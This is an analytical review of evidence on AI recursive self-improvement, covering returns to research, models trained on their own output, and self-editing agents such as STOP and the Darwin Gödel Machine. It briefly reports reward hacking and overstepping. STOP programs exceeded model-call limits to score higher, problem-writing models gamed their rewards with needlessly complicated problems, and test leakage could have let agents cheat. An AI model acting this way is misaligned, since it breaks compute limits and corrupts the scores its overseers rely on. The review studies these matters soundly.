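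The evidence is mixed on how well small experiments predict large ones. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of its model GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of the compute. But Alex Paino, who helped train the later GPT-4.5, has said that many changes look good at small scale and fail at large scale. These observations are compatible, because it is easier to forecast how a known training method will perform with more compute than to tell whether a change to that method will still help.

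Running experiments with less compute helps the feedback loop less than it first appears to, because past research also benefited from such savings. If better algorithms made OpenAI's experimental compute go further after 2022, effective experimental compute grew at 1.3 + 1.1 = 2.4, and research effort grew at 0.67 × 2.4 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.89. That lowers r to 0.58, but u · v rises to one because labour and experiments now both grow with efficiency. Their product therefore rises from 0.32 to 0.58, which is still below one. With an elasticity of substitution of one, this correction can never move the product across that threshold. The correction matters most if the elasticity is below one, where it removes an otherwise absolute ceiling.

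### How fast is efficiency growing?

All these results depend on the figure of 1.1 for efficiency growth, which could be badly wrong. It comes from a study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, which found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given performance fell threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of 3.5-fold for all of training. Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, reviewed the literature and guessed tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Ho's estimate differs partly because Ho tried to account for training after pretraining, about which companies publish very little.

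One common method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it and draw a line through their training compute over time. With only a few models per line, this can give absurd answers. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall more than 200 million-fold in a year. The other method fits a formula to all the models at once. It usually assumes that every company has equally good algorithms at any given time, which is false and can make the estimate much too high or too low.

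The table keeps Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.15 for growth in research effort and changes only the growth of efficiency.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Product with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Ho's interval) | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 2.00 | 0.66 |
| 50-fold (high end of Ho's interval) | 3.40 | 1.12 |

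If efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold, r rises from just below the threshold of one to twice that threshold. But with fixed compute, the product reaches one only if efficiency grows about 33-fold a year. So for the case people worry about most, how compute is treated matters more than whether efficiency grows threefold or tenfold.

Ho also doubts that such large gains came from researchers' inventions. DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, has a broadly similar design, yet tenfold progress a year would make its methods about a million times as efficient. He suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data, including text written by larger models. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Such figures usually leave out the compute used for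 the larger model. Imitation also cannot produce a model better than any that exists, so it is of limited use to a company trying to build one.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained older and newer kinds of language model at several sizes and compared how much compute each needed. Today's models use the transformer, a design that replaced the LSTM. According to Ho, a modern transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 6.3 times the efficiency of an LSTM in runs of 10^15 calculations to 26 times in runs thirty times larger.

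Measured efficiency depends partly on scale, so a company that adopted the transformer and then made no further discoveries would still have seen its measured efficiency rise every year as it trained larger models. Gundlach and colleagues account for a gain of 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.23-fold a year. Most of it came from the move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Tadepalli (2026) calculates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that only about 2.6-fold of the total, or about 9 percent a year, was independent of scale. If this were all that research could deliver on fixed hardware, r would be about 0.08.

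Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. With training compute at 100, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing unless training compute also increases. An automated laboratory in this position could discover much better algorithms and still not produce more capable models.

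The finding involves a long extrapolation, since Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of up to 10^18 calculations and projected the results to 10^23, a hundred thousand times larger. They did not test improvements in data or in the later stages of training. Those may matter more now, since capabilities rose in 2025 without much growth in training compute. Still, the dependence on scale is large even within the range they tested, and most estimates of r don't account for it. Ho concluded that faster measured progress makes a software-driven explosion more likely and dependence on scale makes it less likely. On balance, he thought an explosion less likely than he had before.

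### The estimate of October 2026

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, published a newer estimate on 27 October 2026. It treats the cost of AI labour separately from the range of research tasks that AI can do, because many cheap copies of a system are of little help with a task that none of them can do. In this model, acceleration sustains itself only if the return on efficiency and the return on capability both exceed one. The return on capability depends on how quickly the share of research that only people can do is shrinking.

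Tadepalli estimated a return of 3.45 on capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 on efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). For efficiency, he gave most weight to the compute needed to run models, which determines how many AI researchers a set of chips can run. The compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell 3.22-fold a year. He combined this with three estimates from training to get a growth rate of 0.92, then divided that by the growth rate of staff, 0.86.

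Both returns exceeded one in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, but he warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. Uncertainty about efficiency growth accounted for 45 percent of the variation in the outcome, more than everything else together. The model also omits experimental compute. Dividing 0.92 by Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.15, which includes it, would lower the return on efficiency to 0.80.

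### Why more years of data may not help

These studies measure research effort within a field or company, but useful ideas also come from outside it. For example, language models use residual connections, which pass information between distant layers of a network and were first developed for computer vision. Neither a count of papers on language nor OpenAI's payroll covers the work that produced them. Research outside the leading companies has probably grown more slowly than research inside them, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r.

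Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort also gives r only while efficiency grows steadily. If that growth speeds up, as it may have when companies began training models to reason at length, the true r is higher than the ratio. Effort is becoming harder to measure because AI systems now do some of the research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. An estimate that counts only staff and experiments would miss this effort and overstate r.

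Economists developed the underlying equation to describe whole economies, where research inputs and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Full automation could multiply research labour by thousands within a few years. The equation sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that an unlimited number would produce unlimited progress immediately. In practice, experiments take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

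The hardest problem is that staff, experimental compute and the size of training runs have all grown together. As Chan, Winter and colleagues point out, if larger training runs produced some of the gains attributed to research, the estimates of r are too high for a world with fixed hardware. Companies have never hired many more researchers while their computing power stayed fixed. More years of the same growth would make the averages more precise but wouldn't show which input was responsible, so Ho and Whitfill want experiments that vary the inputs separately.

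## What happens when a model is trained repeatedly on its own output?

Training a small model repeatedly on its own answers avoids the main weakness of the historical record, because the staff and the computing budget can stay the same in every round. Millidge, in *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, called this perhaps one of the simplest self-improvement techniques. Several groups have since published scores for each round. In most of these series the gains shrink within about three rounds, as he expected, and in some the scores then fall. The loops that keep improving for longer have either a reliable check on the answers or a judge that improves along with the model.

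### One round, step by step

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, ran an early version of the loop on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). They used 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, with known answers. Each round had four steps:

1. The model sees ten worked examples, then writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question.
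2. A program discards any reasoning that ended in a wrong answer.
3. For each question it got wrong, the model receives the correct answer as a hint and tries again to write reasoning that leads there.
4. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model on everything that survived, and this copy starts the next round.

Accuracy on held-out questions rose from 36.6 percent to 72.5 percent, almost matching a version of GPT-3 that was 30 times larger. On school maths problems, it rose from 3.1 to 10.7 percent after 46 rounds. Without the hints, progress stops once the model solves no new problems, because a failed problem adds nothing to the training data. The model also needs some initial ability, and GPT-2 was too weak to start improving even on arithmetic. The filter checks only the final answer, and a guess among five choices is right about a fifth of the time, so some bad reasoning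 gets through.

*Beyond Human Data* (2023) applied a similar loop to Google's PaLM 2 models, with 32 attempts at each maths problem and 64 at each coding problem. Both loops relied on answers or tests that people had supplied. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) instead had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 grade its own answers to open-ended requests and train on the grades. Over three rounds, the model got better at both answering and grading.

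*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports a longer series of win rates against GPT-4 Turbo for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. With self-grading, the win rate rose from 22.9 percent before training to 26.9, 30.4, 34.9 and 35.5 percent over four rounds, so the fourth round added very little. When the model also judged its own grading and trained on those judgements, the win rate rose to 27.9, 32.7, 35.5 and 39.4 percent, with no clear slowdown. Other self-grading loops have done worse. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a loop based on a similar model scored 20.3, 21.8 and then 16.9 percent on the same test. It reused the same prompts in every round, which may have contributed to the fall.

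### The generation-verification gap

It may seem odd that a model can learn anything from its own answers, since no new information comes in. The usual explanation is that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a measurable quantity, the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers

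Suppose a model gets 60 percent of its answers right. It reviews them and throws out those it considers wrong, and 65 percent of the rest are right. The gap is 5 points. Training on the kept answers should then raise accuracy by about 5 points, minus whatever the training fails to pass on. If the gap is zero, the filter has nothing to teach. (Training could in principle add more than the gap, for example if mastering easy problems helped with hard ones, but the only extra gain that Song and colleagues saw came from better formatting of answers.)

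They measured the gap in many models by sampling 128 answers to each question. The table shows results for the Qwen-2 family on school maths, with the model giving a reasoned yes-or-no verdict on each answer. The relative gap is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible, averaged over questions.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.2 points | 0.4% |
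| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 1.3 points | 4.5% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.4 points | 16.5% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.5 points | 20.2% |

This directly measures the potential gain from one round across a range of capability. Larger models can remove a larger share of their errors, and Song and colleagues suggest that this share, the relative gap, rises by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But the absolute gap, in points, hardly changes between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and they found no clear trend in it across model families. Whether the returns rise with capability therefore depends on whether the gap is measured in relative or absolute terms, just as the choice of scale mattered with chess ratings.

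The trend is also less regular than it appears in this table. In the older Qwen-1.5 family, the relative gap drops from 14.1 percent at 7 billion parameters to 7.8 percent at 14 billion, then rises to 21.8 percent at 72 billion. The gap also depends on the method of judging. When Song and colleagues used the probability that the model assigned to the word "Correct", the smallest Qwen-2 model had a gap of up to 4.6 points, compared with 2.4 for the largest.

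Using one model to answer and another to judge helps explain why the loop yields less over time. A stronger judge widens the gap for a given model's answers, but with a given judge, the gap narrows as the answering model gets stronger, because its remaining mistakes are harder to spot. A loop that improves the answers faster than the judgement therefore narrows the gap it depends on.

When Song and colleagues repeated the process with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast in the large models as in the small ones. The models' answers also became less varied. After several rounds, a single attempt was more likely to succeed, but a large batch of attempts was less likely to contain a correct answer, probably because the model had settled on wrong answers to some questions. Filtering with the true answers prevented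 this loss of variety, but using the 72-billion-parameter model to judge the 7-billion-parameter model did not.

On trivia questions, the gap never exceeded one point, because checking an answer requires the same knowledge as producing it. Small sudoku puzzles are easy to check in principle, but only models with around 70 billion parameters showed a clear gap on them. Qwen-2's largest model solved 8.8 percent of the puzzles, and keeping only the solutions it rated correct raised accuracy by 17 points. The 7-billion-parameter version had a gap of about zero. A researcher who tested only the smaller models would have concluded that self-improvement on sudoku was impossible.

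### Loops that write their own problems

A training loop with a fixed set of questions eventually runs out of useful ones. Since 2025, several groups have let models write their own questions. This approach imitates game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and used the rules of the game to determine the winner.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which one model both proposes and solves small programming puzzles. Each puzzle gives two of three items (a program, an input and an output), and the model must supply the third. Running the code shows whether the solution is right. The reward for proposing a puzzle is one minus the model's success rate on it, or zero if the model always or never succeeds. This favours puzzles that are hard but solvable.

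Larger models gained more. On a combined score for coding and maths, a 3-billion-parameter model went from 35.0 to 40.7, a 7-billion one from 40.2 to 50.4, and a 14-billion one from 40.1 to 53.3. The last two had almost the same starting score, but the larger one gained 3 points more, so something other than the starting score affected how much they improved. On tests resembling the training puzzles, the smallest model levelled off, while the other two were still improving after 200 training steps.

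*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model without an outside check on its answers. One copy of the model, the Challenger, writes maths questions, and another, the Solver, answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger's reward is highest when about half of the attempts give that answer, and the Solver trains only on questions where three to seven attempts do.

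A 4-billion-parameter Solver improved for three rounds and then got worse. Over the four rounds, the share of majority answers that were right fell from 71 percent to 56, 49 and 42, as graded by another model. Wrong answers can't fully explain the decline, because a 0.6-billion-parameter Solver peaked when 71 percent of its training answers were right, while the larger one kept improving until the figure had fallen to 49 percent. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models also lost variety. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, similarly found steady early gains, but results after the second round varied by model size.

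The loop can keep going for longer if the judge also improves. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a third model, the Judge, alongside the Challenger and Solver. The Judge is trained on pairs of answers in which one is probably better, chosen without using the Judge's own ratings. Some pairs compare the Solver's answer with the Challenger's, because only the Solver has been trained to answer questions. Others compare an answer assembled from smaller sub-questions with one the Solver gave in a single attempt. An outside model preferred the assembled answer only 21 percent of the time in the first round, but more than half the time from the fourth round on.

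When the Judge was also trained, a 4-billion-parameter Solver's scores rose through all ten rounds, from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. With a frozen Judge, the scores levelled off after about three rounds and ended at 52.7 and 16.4. Training the Judge therefore mattered most on open-ended tasks, which have no other standard for a good answer. Although the method's name refers to "zero data", the Judge began as an 8-billion-parameter model that another group had already trained to rate answers. Some of the improvement may have come from transferring this larger model's existing knowledge to the Solver.

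In the longest run, a proof checker verified every answer. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 200 rounds to prove theorems in Lean. They argue that earlier loops of this kind levelled off because the problem-writing model learned to get its reward by writing needlessly complicated problems that didn't help the solving model improve. A proof checker can't prevent this, because it doesn't test whether a problem is useful for training. They therefore had the model also score each new problem for how natural it was and how relevant it was to a list of unsolved target problems. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a model almost 100 times larger did in four attempts at each.

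In theory, such a loop could go much further. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that, under idealised assumptions, the number of proved theorems grows exponentially if the theorems are closely enough connected. This does not imply exponential growth in ability, because a model can accumulate complicated but unimportant theorems.

### Model collapse

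A model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can get steadily worse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) uses the term model collapse for this decline, in which each generation trains on more output from earlier generations. Part of the cause is sampling. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's outputs is of some rare but valuable kind, and the next model trains on a thousand outputs. There is a 37 percent chance that the sample contains none of them. Once a kind of output is missing from the training data, it is unlikely to return, while common outputs, including common mistakes, survive.

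Collapse is avoidable, however. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises work showing that collapse depends largely on whether new output replaces the old data or adds to it, and on how much human-made data remains. Adding helps, but it prevents collapse only under certain conditions. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) argues that the earlier studies assumed no filtering. It analyses retraining with an imperfect filter in linear regression, a very simple statistical model, and finds that the benefit depends on the filter's bias and strictness and on the amount of data.

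The collapse results are therefore weak evidence against loops that check answers with a proof checker or by running code. They are more relevant to R-Zero, where majority voting marks a rare correct answer as wrong, so training makes the Solver less likely to give it.

### From scores to a ratio

The R-Zero series for the 4-billion-parameter Solver is long enough to calculate k, the ratio of each gain to the previous one. The scores are averages over seven maths tests.

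| Round | Score | Gain | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.57 | | |
| 1 | 48.06 | 5.49 | |
| 2 | 48.44 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 49.12 | 0.68 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 46.52 | −2.60 | −3.82 |

The third round's k of 1.79 is a ratio of two very small gains, so it is weak evidence of the start of an explosion. If the second-round score had been 0.3 points higher, k would have been 0.56. The first round produced most of the improvement, and the fourth undid much of it. Even the first gain may be partly due to formatting, as it was in some of Song and colleagues' models.

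The length of a round also varies between systems. R-Zero and J-Zero train the Solver for 15 steps per round, whereas STaR started with 40 steps and usually increased that number by 20 percent each round. Splitting the same training into longer or shorter rounds would change k without changing the model's progress.

More importantly, the model in these series improves at its tasks while the training method stays as people designed it. In R-Zero, a better Solver answers more maths questions, but it doesn't find a better way to train Solvers, and it can't alter the rewards or the filter in the way that an agent can edit its own scaffold. The series therefore can't be used to estimate u, the response of research effort to capability. Changing the method can raise scores more than running extra rounds. In Chu and colleagues' tests on checkable tasks, the same 4-billion-parameter model reached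 49.6 with R-Zero at its best and 54.4 with J-Zero. People produced that difference of almost 5 points by redesigning the loop and adding a pretrained Judge. In Huang and colleagues' series, the second and third rounds of R-Zero together added about one point.

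## What happens when an AI agent rewrites its own code?

When an agent edits its own scaffold, the improved program makes the next improvement. The model inside the agent stays the same, so each round takes little enough compute to repeat many times. Researchers can also compare the results with those from a setup in which the original version of the agent makes all the edits.

### An improver that improves itself

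Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built an early loop of this kind. Their starting program, the improver, receives a piece of code that tries to solve some problem and a function that scores such code. It asks a language model for several better versions, scores them and returns the best one. The improver is also a piece of code, and its own score is the average score of the solutions it returns. So the improver can work on itself:

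improver after t rounds = improver after t − 1 rounds, applied to its own code

The main test was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string has a label that depends on whether some unknown subset of its bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and a few of the labels are wrong. The solution has to predict the labels of new strings, and guessing gets half of them right.

Over one to three rounds of self-improvement, the average score rose with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only three of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3 percent or more, even though GPT-3.5 started with a higher score than GPT-4, 65 percent against 61. GPT-3.5's ideas were mostly reasonable, but it often implemented them badly. One of its strategies was to replace bits of text at random, with a small probability for each line, which did little harm to a short solution but much more to the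 improver's longer code.

The same loop therefore improved performance with one model and reduced it with others, which is early evidence that whether the returns are positive or negative can depend on the model's capability. The evidence is thin, since it covers one puzzle and three models, and Zelikman and colleagues think a better scaffold and a larger budget might make the loop work for some weaker models. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude much from a loop that fails with a small model.

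The improver that GPT-4 developed over four rounds on the bit strings also beat the original on five new problems. The score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 percent on a problem that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of logical conditions, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 percent on one about assigning facilities to locations.

Two problems matter for measuring returns. When the researchers did not strictly enforce the limits on model calls, programs that exceeded the limits scored better, so the loop kept them. Gains from extra computing don't count towards the returns. The scoring function also had a bug that gave some programs an "accuracy" of over 1,000 percent when they returned their predictions in an unexpected format.

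### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Real AI agents cannot produce such proofs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

Their system began with a single coding agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view or overwrite whole files. The system then made 80 new agents, one at a time or a few in parallel:

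1. It picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. A high score raises an agent's chances, and each working child it already has lowers them.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts more, up to 200 for the strongest agents on SWE-bench.

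The formula for choosing parents makes an agent that solves half its tasks about ten times as likely to be picked, at first, as one that solves a fifth. After the stronger agent has produced nine working children, its chances are about the same as those of a childless agent that solves a fifth. The archive lets the search continue from mediocre agents, and this proved useful. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored worse than their own parents.

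The score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. The agents added tools for viewing selected lines and replacing specific text. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Much of the improvement was catching up with human-built scaffolds, because the starting agent was deliberately simple. The best verified open-source scaffold of that kind solved 51.0 percent of the same 200 tasks with the same model.

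### How much of the gain is recursive?

A search that tries 80 modifications and keeps the good ones would find improvements even if the agent making the edits never got better at it. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the original agent made every edit, including edits to agents much better than itself. They also varied the archive and the choice of parents. The Polyglot scores here come from a 50-task subset.

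| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Self-editing, latest agent only, no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Original agent makes all edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Self-editing, best agent always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

With the fixed editor, the search still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. The recursive part of the gain is the remaining 11 and 10 points, or around 40 percent of the total.

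There is also direct evidence that the editors improved. In the full SWE-bench run, 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3 percent) could still edit code, compared with 26 of 80 (32.5 percent) under the fixed editor. The improved agents broke their own code less often, which gave the search more candidates to choose from.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the fixed-editor run cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full run. Part of the cost difference comes from the recursion, since more agents qualified for the longer tests and the better agents tended to use more computing. The fixed-editor run levelled off early, so another $12,000 might not have helped it much, but the researchers did not test this. They reported repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3. The 10-point lead on Polyglot amounts to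 five tasks out of 50.

The size of the recursive part also depends heavily on the search rules. Without an archive, self-editing achieved almost nothing. When the best agent was always the parent, self-editing did about as well as the fixed editor did with the normal choice of parents. People wrote these rules, and the agents could not change them.

The result does support the claim that a better editor finds more improvements, so the feedback, as described earlier, is above zero. Self-sustaining acceleration would also require the feedback to exceed hardening, and a single comparison of final scores can't show whether it does. Some of the benefit may come from improvements that can be made only once. For example, the original agent had to overwrite a whole file to change one line, and adding a proper editing tool makes every later edit easier.

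### Scores picked from many tries

The highest score among 40 agents is partly due to luck. Polyglot gives a rough estimate of this effect because the researchers later tested the starting agent and the winner on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored almost the same as before, 14.2 percent instead of 14.0, but the winner dropped from 38.0 to 30.7, which erased nearly a third of the apparent gain.

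The winning agents also varied in how well their improvements carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the winner of the SWE-bench run solved 59.5 percent of tasks, against 19.0 percent for the starting agent. The Polyglot winner, which had used OpenAI's o3-mini for its test tasks, scored 33.3 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against 32.0 percent for the starting agent, and 36.8 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against 35.6 percent. Zhang and colleagues take these results as a sign that the improvements generalise, but a gain of about one point suggests that most of the Polyglot improvement came from working around o3-mini's weaknesses.

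Cheating was also possible, because o1 saw the official tests for a failed task when it suggested an improvement, and answers could have ended up in an agent's code. The researchers read the edits and found no sign of this. The agent that scored highest on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, and memorised SWE-bench answers could not explain that.

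### Good coders with poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants. On a 60-task version of SWE-bench, the correlation was only 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. It was 0.444 for SICA, a similar system in which the best agent so far makes the next edit, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.383 and 0.274 respectively.

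The correlation is weak partly because of how it is measured. The starting agent usually has a low score, but it is always credited with the best agent's score because every other agent descends from it. Scores based on a few dozen tasks are also noisy, which lowers the correlation. Even so, a researcher who has only a series of task scores has reason to be careful about inferring the strength of the self-improvement loop from them, because they may be a poor measure of how good each agent is at making the next one.

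Wang and colleagues instead propose judging an agent by the combined success rate of the agent and its descendants. If an agent solved 3 of 10 tasks and its descendants solved 27 of 40, the combined rate is 30 out of 50, or 60 percent. This rate had a correlation of 0.778 with the best descendant's score on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot, after the researchers removed the results most directly tied to the score they were predicting.

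Their Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the family rate to choose parents. Its score rose from 40 to 56.7 percent within 800 task attempts, compared with 53.3 percent for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50.0 percent for SICA, which broke down partway through. The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine amounts to two tasks out of 60. The saving in computing time is more convincing. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231, although part of the saving comes from running more of the work in parallel.

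A longer run with GPT-5 mini used 8,000 task attempts and raised the score on all 500 SWE-bench tasks from 53.2 to 61.4 percent, a gain of 8.2 points. On tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search, the gain was 5.3 points. Both gains are much smaller than the 30 points that the Darwin Gödel Machine gained with an older model, starting from 20 percent. The set-ups differ too much for a strict comparison, but smaller gains are what one would expect if a good model needs less help from its scaffold. A better scaffold can make fuller use of a model's abilities, but once it does, further rewriting can add little until someone trains a better model.

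### Scoring the improver itself

Even these agents could rewrite only part of the process. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) objected in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* that self-improving agents mostly depend on fixed loops that people designed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, the agents could not change the step that uses o1 to suggest what to improve.

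Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed this restriction. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and an improver that rewrites both parts. The researchers ran their system on two tasks at once, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. Over 100 iterations, the hyperagents rewrote their own code to include a log of past scores and a memory for notes on which changes had helped.

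The researchers then measured how good the improvers had become. They froze an improver, gave it a task agent and let it produce up to 50 new versions of that agent for an unfamiliar task, grading answers to Olympiad maths problems. The improver's score was the gain in grading accuracy from the first task agent to the best new one, on problems the search had not used. They swapped the improver and the first task agent separately, so they could tell which one affected the results.

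| Improver | First task agent | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Original | Evolved | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Evolved | Original | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

Changing only the improver, while keeping the underlying model and the number of tries the same, is a much better way to measure returns than listing task scores. The evolved improver is clearly better, and almost all of the benefit comes from the improver itself.

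The 62-point gain is harder to interpret. The first task agents scored zero because they did not give their answers in the required format, so an improver could raise the score just by fixing the format so that the model's existing grading ability counted. When the researchers started instead from a grader that people had written, 200 iterations raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 percent, a real but much smaller improvement.

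A longer test found no clear sign of compounding. With 200 iterations and the freedom to keep rewriting themselves, the evolved hyperagents scored 0.64 on maths grading and the original one scored 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved hyperagents improved faster early on. The final scores may be similar because the fixed model limits how much either can improve.

Letting the improver rewrite itself made no visible difference in coding, where the hyperagents gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. On the robot task, a version with a fixed improver scored 0.213 and the full system scored 0.372. But a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task scored 0.348, which was not significantly worse than the full system. So the self-rewriting improver roughly replaced some human engineering. Zhang and colleagues say that their results "do not yet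 establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

### AlphaEvolve and Google's own computing

None of these systems changes its underlying model. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on Google's Gemini models, goes further because some of the programs it improves help train Gemini. As described in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, a language model alters the better ones, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results.

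Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up an important kernel by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. (A kernel is a small routine that runs on the chips; this one multiplies large matrices.) According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule tasks in data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing worldwide. These gains directly reduce the cost of building and running AI, unlike a higher benchmark score, and at Google's scale they are worth a lot of money.

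They provide only weak feedback, though. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a 1 percent saving equals about three days of ordinary progress. The kernel's share of training time also limits the saving. If a 23 percent speed-up saves 1 percent overall, that share is only about 5 percent, so even an infinitely fast kernel would save no more than that.

Suppose, generously, that 1 percent more effective compute makes the next Gemini 1 percent better at finding savings. If the old model would have saved another 1 percent, the new one would save 1.01 percent, so the feedback adds only a hundredth of a percentage point. The easiest savings have also already been made. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* describes a similar pattern in its mathematical work, where early search programs made large gains from simple starting points and later ones specialised in fine-tuning nearly optimal solutions.

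A small gain does not by itself prove that the returns are low, since small gains can compound. A 1 percent improvement every week would come to 68 percent in a year. How much AlphaEvolve speeds up optimisation may therefore matter more than the 1 percent gain. Google DeepMind says that it cut the work of optimising a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system's algorithms were in use across critical parts of Google's infrastructure by May 2026. To estimate the returns, Google would have to give successive Gemini models the same unoptimised code and the same computing budget, and compare how much each one saves.

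## How do AI agents compare with people on AI research tasks?

Several groups give successive models the same research task and the same computing budget, and in some of these tests people attempt the task under the same conditions. The tests measure how much AI research a fixed system can do, which is one link in the self-improvement loop. In 2024, agents outperformed experts when both had two hours, but experts did better when both had eight. As of late 2026, the best models can do much of the well-specified work that takes an expert hours or days, but they remain weaker at judging which research is worth doing.

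### One task from start to score

PostTrainBench measures how well an agent can do post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a useful one. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*, the agent receives a base model with 1 to 4 billion parameters, one H100 (a powerful Nvidia chip for AI) and ten hours. It gets no starting code, suggested strategy or human help. The score is an average over four base models and seven benchmarks.

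OpenAI uses a five-hour version with 12 combinations of model and benchmark, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks.) In one of the 12 tasks, the agent has to make a small Qwen model better at school maths problems:

1. It finds or writes training examples, using the internet and a store of public datasets.
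2. It picks a training method and settings, and runs the training.
3. It tests the result and decides what to change.
4. It submits a model before the time runs out.

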